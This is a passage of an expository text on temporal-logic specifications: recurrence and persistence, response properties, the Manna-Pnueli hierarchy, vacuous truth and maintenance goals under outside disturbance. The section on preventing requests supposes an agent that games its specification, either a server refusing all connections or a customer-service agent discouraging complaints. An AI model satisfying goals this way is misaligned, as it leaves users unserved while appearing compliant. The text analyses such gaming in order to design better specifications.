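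A less confusing pair of names comes from the classification of temporal properties that Manna, in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, proposed with Pnueli. There □◇p is a recurrence property and ◇□p a persistence property. Engineers still use these names, for example Ait Si, Girard and Saoud (2026), in *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers*, who calculate how much disturbance a controller can tolerate for each kind. According to the documentation of Spot, a software library for LTL, 12 of 55 common specification patterns fall into the recurrence class and only 1 into the persistence class. (Most of the rest are safety properties, and the recurrence class contains more than formulas of the bare form □◇p.)

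Control theory has a third meaning, which is older and concerns systems with continuous quantities. Cámara, Papadopoulos and colleagues, in *Towards Bridging the Gap between Control and Self-Adaptive System Properties*, give it as follows. Let y(t) be the output of the system at time t and y° the value it is supposed to have. The system is stable if

for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that ‖y(0) − y°‖ < δ implies ‖y(t) − y°‖ < ε for all t > 0.

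In other words, however narrow a band around y° we choose, the output stays inside it provided it starts close enough. For a fixed pair of tolerances, Cámara and colleagues translate this into temporal logic as

(error < δ) → □(error < ε).

The formula does not require the output to get any closer to y°, but asymptotic stability also requires the error to tend to zero. This means that ◇□(error < ε) holds for every ε > 0, so asymptotic stability is a family of persistence properties, one for each ε. Cámara and colleagues also use ◇□ to define the settling time, which is how long the system takes to enter the band and stay there.

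The first half of the implication has no temporal operator before it, so it applies only at position 0. When Cámara and colleagues apply the formula to the response times of an auction website, they explain it as meaning that once the error becomes small, it stays within the band. That reading would need another □ before the implication. Without it, a website that starts out far too slow satisfies the formula whatever happens next.

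Suppose a room's target temperature is 21 °C. Let δ be 1 degree and ε be 3 degrees, and let E contain the temperatures within 1 degree of the target. None of the trajectories below satisfies all three properties.

| Temperature | (error < 1) → □(error < 3) | □◇E | ◇□E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21, 23, 23, 23, … | T | F | F |
| 30, 30, 30, 30, … | T | F | F |
| 21, 30, 21, 30, … | F | T | F |
| 21, 30, 21, 21, … | F | T | T |

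So neither recurrence nor persistence implies stability in the control-theoretic sense or follows from it. Bisoffi and Dimarogonas likewise warn that a recurrent set need not be stable in that sense. Özveren and Willsky (1989), in *Output Stabilizability of Discrete Event Dynamic Systems*, use the word "stability" but concede that one might more correctly regard their notions as "resiliency or error-recovery". Below, "stability" means □◇φ and "persistence" means ◇□φ.

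### Returning and staying

Many everyday examples of "keeping things in order" require staying in good states, not just returning to them. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) formalise this task in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They treat an agent and its environment as one deterministic system, in which each joint state fixes the next. An observer picks a good set G of joint states, such as those in which a thermostat's room is between 19 °C and 25 °C. The agent is a "good regulator" if G contains a non-empty set R that is "forward-closed", meaning that the system cannot leave R once it is inside.

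In LTL terms, an agent is a good regulator exactly when the trajectory from at least one starting state satisfies □G. Every trajectory that starts in R satisfies □G. Conversely, if some trajectory satisfies □G, the states along it form a suitable R, because each state's successor is also on the trajectory.

Regulation therefore differs from stability in two ways. Regulation requires the system to stay in the good range G, but only from suitable starting states, whereas stability allows the system to leave G but requires it to return from every state. A crude thermostat might make the temperature swing between 17 °C and 27 °C, passing through G each time. It is stable with respect to G but is not a good regulator, since every trajectory leaves G again. Another thermostat might hold the room at exactly 21 °C but shut down permanently if it ever detects a temperature below 15 °C. It is a good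 regulator but is not stable.

Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently with new sensor input. Unlike the theorem of Richens and colleagues, theirs covers endless tasks and agents that see only part of their surroundings. But its conclusion is much weaker. The beliefs depend on which G and R the observer picks, and the model they form may be trivial.

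### When the objective is itself temporal

So far the objective under □◇ has been a set of states. It can also be a temporal formula, such as collecting a parcel (c) and then delivering it (g), but □◇ removes much of the formula's structure.

Take until first:

□◇(p U q) = □◇q

Whenever p U q is true, q is true at that position or later, so if p U q is true at infinitely many positions, q is too. Conversely, p U q is true wherever q is. Requiring p U q infinitely often is therefore equivalent to requiring q infinitely often, whether or not p holds in the meantime.

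Order disappears as well:

□◇(p ∧ ◇q) = □◇p ∧ □◇q

If the left side holds, p occurs infinitely often and each occurrence has a q at the same position or later, so q also occurs infinitely often. If the right side holds, there is always another q ahead, so ◇q is true at every position, including those where p is true. "Keep collecting and then delivering" is therefore equivalent to "keep collecting, and keep delivering". This makes some sense on an endless trajectory, since more deliveries follow every collection.

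In the strict sequential goal ¬c U (c ∧ ○g), the until rules out failed attempts. Under □◇ the until is redundant, and the goal reduces to □◇(c ∧ ○g), which permits any number of failed attempts. The ○ still matters, because a robot that endlessly collects, waits one step, delivers and waits again satisfies □◇c ∧ □◇g but not □◇(c ∧ ○g).

With □ as the inner operator, stability turns into persistence:

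□◇□p = ◇□p

The formulas □◇□p and ◇□p are equivalent, so a system that keeps returning to a condition it can never leave needs to reach that condition only once. Once □p is true, it remains true at every later position. So if □p is ever true, then from every position there is a position at or after it where □p is true, which means ◇□p implies □◇□p. The converse holds because what is true at every position is true at position 0.

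Let h mean that a robot is at home and d that it is at the depot. The formulas □◇(h ∨ d) and □◇h ∨ □◇d are equivalent, because infinitely many visits to the two places must include infinitely many to at least one of them. A robot told to keep returning to "home or the depot" can therefore meet the specification without ever visiting one of them. Like ◇ alone, □◇ doesn't distribute over conjunction. A robot that alternates between home and the depot satisfies □◇h ∧ □◇d but not □◇(h ∧ d).

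### Why the beginning never matters

A property is prefix-independent if adding, removing or altering a finite beginning of the trajectory never changes whether the property holds. For every LTL formula φ that uses only future operators, □◇φ is prefix-independent.

To prove this, let J be the set of positions j at which τ[j] ⊨ φ. By the argument used above for E, τ satisfies □◇φ exactly when J is infinite. Let τ′ be the result of replacing the first m positions of τ with any m′ positions, where m or m′ may be zero. Then τ′[m′ + j] = τ[m + j] for every j ≥ 0. The truth of φ at a position depends only on the suffix from that position, so φ holds at m′ + j in τ′ exactly when it holds at m + j in τ. Since m and m′ are finite, φ holds at infinitely many positions of τ′ exactly when J is infinite. So τ′ satisfies □◇φ exactly when τ does.

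The proof would fail if φ could refer to the past. Let φ mean "an alarm has sounded at some time up to now", and suppose the only alarm sounds at position 0. Then φ is true at every position, and deleting position 0 makes it false at every remaining position.

Conversely, every prefix-independent LTL property ψ has the form □◇φ. Such a ψ holds either at every position of a trajectory or at none, so it is equivalent to □◇ψ, and we can take φ to be ψ itself. This settles part of the disagreement over names, since persistence, ◇□p, is the special case of □◇φ in which the objective is □p. The control-theoretic property is not prefix-independent, so no choice of φ makes □◇φ equivalent to it. On the temperatures 30, 21, 30, 21, …, it is true because the room starts too far from the target, but if we delete the first position, it is false because the room starts at 21 °C and then leaves the band.

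Prefix-independence is what we want if early mistakes are forgivable. Kumar and colleagues also allow early mistakes in "language stability", their alternative to the definition they found too restrictive. It requires a fixed number N such that every sequence of events the system can produce becomes legal after removing at most N events from its beginning. But if early mistakes are unforgivable, prefix-independence is a serious defect. A robot that falls down the stairs on its first day still satisfies □◇h if it is repaired and comes home every evening from then on. Replacing h with another φ can't forbid the fall, because "never enter the stairwell" depends on the beginning of the trajectory and no □◇φ does.

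One way around the problem is to give the system a memory. Bisoffi and Dimarogonas use the fact that every LTL formula has a corresponding Büchi automaton, a finite machine that reads a trajectory step by step and has some states marked as "accepting". The trajectory satisfies the formula if at least one of the automaton's runs on it visits accepting states infinitely often. The automaton for "never enter the stairwell" needs only two states. It starts in "clean", which is accepting. When the robot first enters the stairwell, the automaton moves to "violated" and stays there. The robot obeys the rule exactly when the automaton is in "clean" infinitely often.

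This doesn't contradict the proof, because "clean" records what happened before, not a fact about the robot's present or future. With a suitable automaton running alongside, always-eventually can therefore express any LTL formula. Ait Si and colleagues use this to extend their results on recurrence to every formula that has a deterministic Büchi automaton.

### How long the system may stay away

The formula □◇h sets no limit on the time between visits. Suppose a robot is home only at positions 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. It satisfies □◇h because there is always a later power of two. But each absence is about twice as long as the last, and the frequency of its visits tends to zero. The robot has been home 11 times by position 1,024 (about 1.1% of the time) and 21 times by position 1,048,576 (about 0.002%).

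This can't happen in a finite system in which every trajectory satisfies □◇E. If there are b states outside E, no absence can last longer than b positions. A system that spent b + 1 consecutive positions outside E would be in the same state at two of them. The steps between those two positions would form a cycle that avoids E, and since the next step depends only on the current state, the system could repeat the cycle forever and violate □◇E.

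In general, Özveren and Willsky state, a system is stable exactly when it has no cycles that avoid E. The machine that alternates between "broken" and "on display" is on such a cycle. Stability is therefore quick to check. Özveren and Willsky mention a test that takes time quadratic in the number of states, and Kumar and colleagues reduce this to linear time.

The bound doesn't apply to the robot with growing absences, because that robot has to keep track of ever longer waiting times, which no finite memory can do. For a policy with finite memory, the bound becomes b times the number of memory configurations. A 30-bit memory has over a billion configurations, so a robot could stay away for a billion steps without violating the bound or the specification. If we need the robot home within a hundred steps, the specification has to include that deadline.

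### A random agent succeeds at every □◇ goal

In the theorem of Richens and colleagues, competence at finite goals reveals how the environment works. A short derivation shows that competence at endless goals can reveal nothing about it.

Take an irreducible environment with n states, as in that theorem. The agent picks every action at random, with equal probabilities, and pays no attention to the state. Fix a target state s. From every state there is some sequence of at most n actions that can lead to s, and the agent might pick exactly those actions. So its chance of visiting s within the next n steps is greater than zero wherever it is. Let q be the smallest of these chances over all n starting states, which is also greater than zero. The probability that the agent misses s for m blocks of n steps in a row is at most

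(1 − q)ᵐ,

which tends to zero as m grows. So from every state, ◇s holds with probability 1.

The rest of the proof follows the earlier one, but with probabilities. The formula □◇s fails only if ◇s fails at some position. The probability of this is 0 at each position, and the sum over all positions is still 0, so the random agent satisfies □◇s with probability 1. This holds for every state s, so the agent also satisfies □◇E with probability 1 for every non-empty set E.

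This is true even of the composite goals in Richens and colleagues' proof. If a finite sequence of events starting from a state s achieves a goal ψ, the random agent has a non-zero chance of producing that sequence each time it visits s. Because it visits s infinitely often, it achieves ψ infinitely often, again with probability 1. A questioner would learn nothing from the agent's choice between □◇ψ₁ and □◇ψ₂, because an agent that knows nothing about the environment is already optimal for both.

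Richens and colleagues assume a deterministic agent, but randomness isn't essential here either. The agent could work through a list of all finite action sequences without looking at the state. Some single sequence has a non-zero chance of passing through s from every starting state. We can build it by taking a sequence that works for the first state and extending it to cover each of the others. That sequence appears infinitely often in the list, as part of longer ones, so the agent visits s infinitely often with probability 1.

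A skilled agent differs from a random one in how quickly it reaches a good state. Suppose a door has a ten-digit code, any wrong digit sends the user back to the beginning, and the door locks again after each opening. Someone who knows the code opens the door after ten key presses. An agent pressing keys at random needs about 11 billion on average, or roughly 350 years at one press per second. Both satisfy "the door is open infinitely often" with probability 1, so both get a perfect score.

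The derivation depends on irreducibility. If the environment contains a reachable trap, such as a motor that can break permanently, a random agent will eventually fall into it, so an agent that keeps satisfying □◇s must have some way of avoiding it. Adding a safety property has a similar effect. In an irreducible environment with a stairwell, a random agent satisfies □◇h with probability 1 but □◇h ∧ □¬e with probability 0, because it also enters the stairwell infinitely often.

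Özveren and colleagues' original definition is stricter than requiring a return to good states with probability 1, because it covers every possible trajectory. A random agent could press the wrong key forever, and the operator's repairs could be rejected forever. If each repair has an even chance of approval, the machine returns to "idle" with probability 1 after every failure, but the system is still unstable under this definition. A policy satisfies the definition only if it excludes every cycle that avoids the good states, which a random agent does only in an environment that has no such cycles.

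## A server that answers every request: response properties

A stable system has to keep returning to its good states whatever else happens, but a server only has to answer the requests it receives. If no request ever arrives, the server may stay idle forever. □◇(the server answers) would be the wrong specification, because every server without clients would violate it.

A response property, □(p → ◇q), fits this case. It means that whenever the trigger p holds, the response q holds then or later. Murray and colleagues read it as "p leads to q". Gordon (2011), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, applies such properties to an imaginary planetary mission. A far rover hands samples to a second rover, which takes them to a lander, and each of the three machines follows a plan with only two or three states. The requirement is that whenever the far rover delivers, the lander eventually receives. Gordon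 remarks that most readers probably couldn't tell from the diagrams whether the combined plans meet it. A model checker, which is a program that searches every state a system can reach, confirmed that they do. (Gordon's main question is whether such properties survive when the agents learn new plans.)

For the server, let p mean that a request arrives and q that the server sends an answer. If the trajectory repeats {p}, {}, {q}, {} forever, there is always another answer ahead, so ◇q is true everywhere and the response property holds. On {}, {}, {}, …, p is false everywhere, so p → ◇q is true everywhere. The property holds here too, although the server never answers anything. On {p}, {q}, {p}, {}, {}, …, the second request gets no answer:

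| Formula | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 onward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | T | F | T | F | F |
| q | F | T | F | F | F |
| ◇q | T | T | F | F | F |
| p → ◇q | T | T | F | T | T |
| □(p → ◇q) | F | F | F | T | T |

The implication fails only at position 2, which makes the whole formula false at position 0. The formula is true from position 3 on, because the unanswered request is in the past and standard LTL has no operators for the past.

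### Stability as a response to failure

Stability is a special case of a response property. If p is "true", the trigger holds at every position, and □(true → ◇q) simplifies to □◇q. If p is ¬q, the formula is □(¬q → ◇q). The implication ¬q → ◇q means that q holds now or ◇q holds. Since "eventually" includes the present, this is equivalent to ◇q, so the whole formula is again □◇q.

Under the second substitution, stability can be read as the system responding to every failure of its objective by restoring that objective. For the machine that breaks down, the trigger is being outside the good states and the response is being back in them.

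The two formulas also agree on any trajectory with infinitely many triggers. Suppose □(p → ◇q) holds and p occurs infinitely often. Every position has a trigger ahead of it and a response at or after that trigger, so □◇q holds. Conversely, □◇q makes ◇q true at every position, so it implies □(p → ◇q) for every p. The two specifications for a server can therefore differ only if requests eventually stop.

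### Why no □◇φ can replace it

Consider a trajectory A with one request and then nothing, {p}, {}, {}, …, and a trajectory B on which nothing happens, {}, {}, {}, …. A violates □(p → ◇q) and B satisfies it. Without its first position, A has the same propositions as B at every position. For every φ that uses only future operators, □◇φ is prefix-independent, so it has the same truth value on A and B. Hence no such □◇φ is equivalent to □(p → ◇q), and response properties are a strict extension of stability.

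The proof uses a position with a request but no answer, and a position with neither. If either kind of position can't occur, the response property can be written as □◇φ. If every position without an answer has a request, the property reduces to □◇q, by the substitution p = ¬q. If every request gets an answer in the same step, the property is always true, so it is equivalent to □◇true. When both kinds of position can occur in any order, no formula of the form □◇φ can express the property.

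Whether a trajectory satisfies a response property can depend on its beginning. Adding a beginning that contains a request nothing answers can turn satisfaction into violation. Removing a beginning never does, because each remaining request still has the same future.

The extension also covers the rule "never enter the stairwell" from the previous section, which has the form □¬p. If q is "false", no response is possible, so the response property □(p → ◇false) is equivalent to □¬p.

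### One bit of memory

A request is pending at a position if it has arrived and the server has sent no answer in that step or since. One bit, starting at 0, is enough to track this. An answer sets it to 0, a request without an answer in the same step sets it to 1, and otherwise it keeps its value. The bit is 1 forever on A and 0 forever on B, even though the two trajectories have the same propositions from position 1 on.

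With this bit, the response property becomes a stability property:

□(p → ◇q) = □◇(no request is pending)

Suppose first that □(p → ◇q) holds. Then for every position i there is a position k ≥ i at which no request is pending. If no request is pending at i, let k = i. Otherwise, some request arrived at a position j ≤ i, and the server sent no answer from j through i. By the property, the server answers at some k ≥ j, which must be later than i, and no request is pending at k.

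Now suppose that □◇(no request is pending) holds and that a request arrives at position j. Then no request is pending at some position k ≥ j, so the server must have sent an answer at some position from j to k. So ◇q is true at j. Since j was arbitrary, □(p → ◇q) holds.

Manna and Pnueli state this equivalence using a past operator instead of the bit. The formula φ S ψ, "φ since ψ", is true at position i if ψ held at some k ≤ i and φ has held at every position from k + 1 through i. "No request is pending" then means either (¬p) S q is true or no request has ever arrived. The strictness proof doesn't apply here because its φ could refer only to the present and the future.

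The previous section's bound on absences in finite systems also applies here. If the server and its clients together have n states, and the server answers every request on every trajectory, then it answers each one within n steps.

### The hierarchy of temporal properties

The equivalence also explains how Manna and Pnueli classify response properties. They start from a set of finite beginnings, which we call good. A safety property requires all the beginnings of a trajectory to be good, a guarantee property at least one, a recurrence property infinitely many, and a persistence property all but finitely many. Two larger classes, obligation and reactivity, consist of logical combinations of these four kinds of property.

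In the table below, α and β stand for formulas whose truth at a position depends only on the trajectory up to and including that position.

| Class | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | □α | The server never answers before the first request. |
| Guarantee | ◇α | The server finishes starting up. |
| Obligation | □α ∨ ◇β, or several of these joined by "and" | If a disk ever fails, the server sends an alarm at some time. |
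| Recurrence | □◇α | The server answers every request. |
| Persistence | ◇□α | If the main disk fails, the backup eventually runs without interruption. |
| Reactivity | □◇α ∨ ◇□β, or several of these joined by "and" | If infinitely many requests arrive, the server sends infinitely many answers. |

The names of the property classes have changed over the years, and Manna and Pnueli apologise for the changes. Manna (2009), in *CS256/Winter 2009 Lecture #5*, calls the recurrence class "response", as does George Mason University's *Specification Checking*. In this section, "response property" means only □(p → ◇q).

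Every safety or guarantee property is also an obligation property, and every obligation property is both a recurrence and a persistence property. For example, the safety property □α is equivalent to the recurrence property □◇(α has held at every position so far), which uses memory in the same way as the pending bit. Manna and Pnueli also show that any property in both the recurrence and persistence classes is an obligation property. Every LTL formula is equivalent to some reactivity formula, so the reactivity class contains all the others.

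Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, list a seventh class at the bottom of the hierarchy, the "finitary" properties, which are both safety and guarantee properties. Checking a fixed number of steps is enough to tell whether such a property holds. An example is p ∧ ○p, "a request arrives in each of the first two steps".

Negation swaps recurrence with persistence, just as it swaps safety with guarantee. The negation of □(p → ◇q) is ◇(p ∧ □¬q), which means some request never gets an answer. Written with the bit, this is ◇□(a request is pending), a persistence property.

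Manna and Pnueli's recurrence properties have the form □◇α, where α may refer to the past but not to the future. The formulas □◇φ that express stability here have the opposite restriction on φ. Persistence, ◇□p, can be written as □◇□p, which has the form □◇φ, but it isn't a recurrence property. The response property is a recurrence property, but it needs memory to be written as □◇φ.

Always-eventually with memory is enough for many practical purposes. All but 3 of the 55 patterns in Spot's *Exploring the temporal hierarchy of Manna & Pnueli* are recurrence properties, counting the smaller classes that recurrence contains. A property is a recurrence property exactly when a deterministic Büchi automaton can recognise it. For □(p → ◇q), that automaton needs only two states, one for each value of the bit.

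### Weaker promises

Two formulas look similar to the response property but require less. ◇p → ◇q, which Murray and colleagues call "correlation", requires the server to send an answer at some time if a request ever arrives. □◇p → □◇q requires the server to send infinitely many answers if infinitely many requests arrive.

| Trajectory | ◇p → ◇q | □◇p → □◇q | □(p → ◇q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| {p}, then nothing forever | F | T | F |
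| {p}, {q}, then {p} forever | T | F | F |
| {q}, {p}, then nothing forever | T | T | F |
| {p}, {q}, repeated forever | T | T | T |

The response property implies both of the others, neither of which implies the other. Even together, those two don't imply the response property, as the third trajectory shows. Correlation holds there because of an answer that came before the request. Manna and Pnueli give a version that rules this out, equivalent to ◇p → ◇(p ∧ ◇q), which requires an answer at or after at least one request but still lets the server ignore all later requests.

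The formula □◇p → □◇q permits the server to ignore any finite number of requests. Manna and Pnueli warn against taking this permission literally. A server can't wait to see whether infinitely many requests arrive before responding, so a sensible implementation has to try to answer all of them. The formula only allows some of those attempts to fail.

This tolerance helps describe how a computer shares its time between processes. "Strong fairness" means that if an operation is possible infinitely often, the computer carries it out infinitely often. "Weak fairness" guarantees this only for an operation that stays possible from some point on. Weak fairness has the form □◇(the operation is impossible or the computer carries it out), so it is a recurrence property.

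### Families and chains

A server with many clients needs a family of response properties, □(pᵢ → ◇qᵢ), one for each client i and each with its own pending bit. Combining these bits into the single requirement □◇(no client has a pending request) is too strong, because it can fail even when every request is answered. Suppose client 1 sends requests at positions 0, 4, 8, … and gets answers at 3, 7, 11, …, while client 2 sends requests at 2, 6, 10, … and gets answers at 5, 9, 13, …. Every request is answered, but at least one client is waiting at every position.

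A monitor can check the clients in turn. It waits for a moment when client 1 has nothing pending, then for one when client 2 has nothing pending, and then starts again. The server satisfies both response properties exactly when the monitor completes infinitely many rounds. Manna and Pnueli use a past-operator version of this idea to prove that the conjunction of two recurrence properties is also a recurrence property. So any finite family of response properties is equivalent to a single formula □◇α.

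Response properties also form chains. If □(p → ◇q) and □(q → ◇r) hold, so does □(p → ◇r), because each p has a q at or after it, and that q has an r at or after it. In his lecture, Manna describes a resource allocator as such a chain. A client's request leads to a grant, the grant leads the client to release the resource, and the release leads the allocator to withdraw the grant. The obligations alternate between the allocator and the client, so the allocator can keep serving others only if clients return the resource.

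A chain can have a different length for each request. Suppose requests wait in a queue, and a request at any place in the queue eventually moves forward or gets an answer. Each request starts at a finite place and can move forward only finitely many times, so every request eventually gets an answer, however long the queue grows. This argument uses the general method that Manna and Pnueli describe for proving that something good eventually happens, which is induction on a measure of how far away it is.

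The response can also be a sequence of events, such as one of the sequential goals in Richens and colleagues' theorem. Let t mean that a customer places an order, c that a robot collects a parcel and g that it delivers. The property □(t → ◇(c ∧ ◇g)) requires a collection and then a delivery after every order. Always-eventually alone can't express this sequence, because □◇(c ∧ ◇g) is equivalent to □◇c ∧ □◇g. With a trigger, the order of events matters. The trajectory {t}, {g}, {c} and then nothing forever satisfies □(t → ◇c) ∧ □(t → ◇g) but not □(t → ◇(c ∧ ◇g)).

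Sometimes we also care about what happens between trigger and response. Murray and colleagues give the example of a traffic light with the rule □(red → (◇green ∧ (¬green U yellow))). When the light is red, it must eventually turn green, but not before it has been yellow. Similarly, the response property for client 1 allows the server to serve client 2 any finite number of times first. Manna's lecture adds a safety property, "1-bounded overtaking", which lets the server serve client 2 at most once while client 1 is waiting.

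### How often engineers use them

In the largest early survey, engineers wrote response properties more often than any other kind. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999), in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, including published papers, other researchers and student projects. The subjects ranged from communication protocols to avionics and databases. They compared each specification by hand with a short list of patterns, and 511 (92%) matched one.

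Response accounted for 245 specifications, or 44% of the collection. The next most common patterns were "p always holds", with 119, and "p never holds", with 85. Of the 245 response properties, 241 applied to the whole run of the system. Only 8 specifications were longer response chains. Dwyer and colleagues also found 41 response properties that forbid some event between trigger and response, and 8 that require the response at the very next step.

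By contrast, they mention only 13 specifications of the form "infinitely often p", which they counted under "p always holds". So in this sample, engineers specified response properties far more often than plain stability.

The sample wasn't random, and 304 of the specifications came from the three researchers, their collaborators and their students. But response was also the most common pattern among the 251 written by other people.

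### Shared answers and unrelated answers

One objection to □(p → ◇q) is that a single answer can satisfy any number of requests. If a thousand requests arrive and the server then sends one answer, every request has an answer after it, so the property holds. Dwyer and colleagues point out that the response pattern doesn't guarantee a one-to-one match between requests and answers.

Whether this is a defect depends on the application. If three people pull the same fire alarm, one evacuation is enough. For a web server, the natural remedy is to give each client its own pair of propositions. If a client can send several requests, we can also forbid a new request while the last is pending, with □(p → ○(¬p W q)), though this constrains the client rather than the server.

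LTL can't require a separate answer for each request when an unlimited number of requests all look alike. A formula that required at least as many answers as requests would have a Büchi automaton with finitely many states. During a long enough series of requests, the automaton would be in the same state twice. Repeating the steps between those two points would add requests without adding answers, and the automaton would still accept the trajectory.

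Another objection is that the answer can be unrelated to the request. A server that sends a message every minute without reading its input satisfies □(p → ◇q). In an irreducible environment, the random agent from the previous section also satisfies it with probability 1, because it satisfies □◇q for every q that is possible in some state, and □◇q implies □(p → ◇q) for every p.

Adding a precedence property rules out some of these cases. The formula ¬q W p means that the server sends no answer before the first request, and Dwyer and colleagues note that precedence and response often go together. But after a single request, the server may send as many unsolicited answers as it likes. A stricter rule, which we can apply client by client, is

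(¬q W p) ∧ □(q → ○(¬q W p)).

This requires a new request before each new answer.

Even together, the two rules don't express causation. If requests happen to arrive once a minute, just before the server's automatic message, the trajectory satisfies both rules. To tell whether the request caused the answer, we need to know what would have happened without it, and a single trajectory doesn't contain that information. Checking the rules on every possible trajectory helps a lot, because if clients can send requests at any time or not at all, some trajectories have no request in a given minute, and the automatic message then breaks the precedence rule.

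### Preventing the requests

A server can also satisfy □(p → ◇q) by refusing all connections, so that no request ever arrives. A formula is vacuously true when it holds only because its trigger never occurs. The simplest test is to replace the response q with false. If a policy still satisfies □(p → ◇false), which is equivalent to □¬p, on all its trajectories, then we can't infer from its success how it would respond to a request.

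Specifications that apply to only part of a trajectory have the same weakness. Dwyer and colleagues, for example, allow a pattern to apply only between two events. A rule that covers the time between a user's login and logout is true if nobody ever logs in.

Manna and Pnueli give a classic case of an incomplete specification. Several processes share a resource, and the specification requires only that no two of them use it at once. A program that never lets any process use the resource satisfies this. To exclude such programs, they add the response property that whenever a process is trying to get access, it eventually succeeds.

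The addition also catches less obvious mistakes. In Manna's lecture, two processes each raise a flag when they want to use a shared resource, then wait until the other's flag is down. They never use it at the same time, but if both raise their flags before either checks, both wait forever. The corrected program, Peterson's algorithm, also records which process asked last and lets the other one go first.

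But the added response property can itself be vacuously true. A program that stops every process from trying to get access satisfies both this property and the original rule.

This is especially worrying for an agent that maximizes its probability of satisfying the specification. Suppose each of a hundred clients sends one request, the specification contains a separate response property for each client, and the server answers each request independently with probability 0.99. The server then satisfies the specification with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A server that refuses all connections satisfies it with probability 1, so it is optimal by this measure even though it is useless.

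We could require requests to arrive, by adding ◇p or □◇p, but then whether the server meets the specification would depend on its clients' behaviour, and a server that nobody wants to use would fail. A weaker requirement is that at least one possible trajectory of the policy contains a request. This excludes a server that refuses everyone, but not one that accepts a single connection and then closes for good. Adding □◇(the server accepts connections) excludes that server too, but not one that accepts connections only when nobody is trying to connect.

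A better remedy is to choose an earlier trigger that the agent can't affect. Let w mean that a client tries to connect, whether or not the server lets the request through. Under □(w → ◇q), the server can't avoid the obligation to answer by refusing the connection, because the attempt has already triggered it. A designer can split this property into □(w → ◇p) and □(p → ◇q), and check separately that requests get through and that they get answers.

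The remedy works only if the agent has no influence over w. A customer-service agent might persuade people that complaining is pointless, so that they stop getting in touch. Discouraging complaints wouldn't help the agent if the trigger were "the customer has a problem with the product", but a specification can use this trigger only if its propositions describe customers' problems as well as their messages.

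## A system disturbed from outside: maintenance goals and assumptions about the environment

The server's clients only gave it work, but in other systems outsiders also delay or undo the agent's work. People may keep using a room that a cleaner is supposed to keep tidy, or other programs may change a database while its repair rules are running. An agent in such a system can do everything right and still violate □◇E.

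Nakamura and colleagues show this with a system of five states, s1 to s5, whose good states are E = {s4, s5}. The numbers name states, not positions on a trajectory. Besides the agent's control actions, the system has two exogenous actions, e1 and e2, which the agent doesn't choose.

| State | Control action | Exogenous actions |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | a1, leads to s2 | none |
| s2 | a2, leads to s4 | e1, leads to s3; e2, leads back to s2 |
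| s3 | a3, leads to s4 | none |
| s4 | a4, leads to s5 | none |
| s5 | a5, leads to s4 | none |

The agent follows a control law K, which prescribes the one control action available in each state. Only one action happens at each step, so if e1 or e2 happens at s2, the agent doesn't get to act. The action e1 does little harm, because the agent can still reach s4 from s3. But e2 uses up the step and leaves the system where it was, and it can happen again at the next step. One possible trajectory is therefore

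s1, a1, s2, e2, s2, e2, s2, e2, …

This trajectory never reaches E, so □◇E is false on it. Since stability requires □◇E on every possible trajectory, the system is unstable from s1 and s2. The control law is still correct, because at s2 it prescribes a2, which leads directly into E, but the agent never gets to carry it out.

Suppose another agent could also do nothing at s2, and did so forever. It would produce the same sequence of states, so no formula about states alone could distinguish the agent that is prevented from acting from the one that doesn't try. We therefore need a proposition about actions, so let x be true at every position where the action is exogenous.

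### Maintainability

Nakamura and colleagues propose a weaker goal, which requires the agent to reach E only if it is left alone for long enough. Given a set S of initial states and a control law K, the closure of S contains every state the system can reach from S through the actions K prescribes and any possible exogenous actions. S is k-maintainable with respect to E if some K leads from every state in the closure to E in at most k steps, provided no exogenous action occurs during those steps.

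The closure includes every state in which a disturbance can leave the system, so after each disturbance the agent again needs at most k undisturbed steps.

In the example, the closure of {s1} contains all five states. The agent needs two undisturbed steps from s1, one from s2 or s3, and none from s4 or s5, so the smallest possible k is 2. Nakamura and colleagues give "at most 3 transitions", which is correct but not the tightest bound.

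For k = 2, every trajectory has to satisfy

□((¬x ∧ ○¬x) → (E ∨ ○E ∨ ○○E)).

If the agent acts at two steps in a row, the system must be in E at the start of those steps, between them or right after them. The trajectory on which e2 repeats forever satisfies this, because the agent never acts twice in a row. An agent that goes from s1 to s2 and then chooses to do nothing violates it, because it has acted twice without reaching E. This violation can be detected after two steps, so maintainability for a fixed k is a safety property, whereas no finite record is enough to detect a violation of □◇E.

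Nakamura and colleagues introduced special temporal operators to express their goal because they evaluated ordinary LTL on states only. In the journal version, *Maintenance Goals of Agents in a Dynamic Environment* (2008), Baral, Eiter and colleagues note that ordinary LTL is enough if a proposition records the interference. Their formula marks the state after an exogenous action, not the action itself, so it allows the agent one extra step after each disturbance.

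### Building the control law

In the five-state system the agent has no choice of actions, but usually someone has to find a suitable K. Nakamura and colleagues' algorithm keeps a list of states, which at first contains only the initial ones, and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a state on the list that has no action yet.
2. Find a shortest path from it to E that uses only control actions. If there is no such path, report failure.
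3. Let K prescribe the first action of that path.
4. Add to the list the state this action leads to, and every state to which an exogenous action could lead instead.

From s1, the shortest path is a1, a2, so K prescribes a1 and s2 joins the list. From s2, the algorithm chooses a2 and adds s4, and it also adds s3 because of e1. From s3, it chooses a3. The last two states are already in E, and any action works there. The algorithm stops when every state on the list has an action, and the list at that point is the closure.

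The path has to be a shortest one, not just one without superfluous steps. Suppose the agent can go directly into E from either u or v, and can also move between u and v. Neither the path from u through v to E nor the path from v through u to E has a step that the agent could leave out. But if K prescribes the first action of each, the agent goes back and forth between u and v forever.

Baral and colleagues point out that this algorithm can report failure when a suitable control law exists. In one of their example systems, the agent can get from state b to the goal h in two steps, through f, or in three, through c and d. At f, an exogenous action can push the system into g, which it can't leave. The shortest-path algorithm sends the agent to f, adds g to the list, finds no path from g and reports failure. No exogenous action can disturb the longer route, so a control law that takes it is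 3-maintaining.

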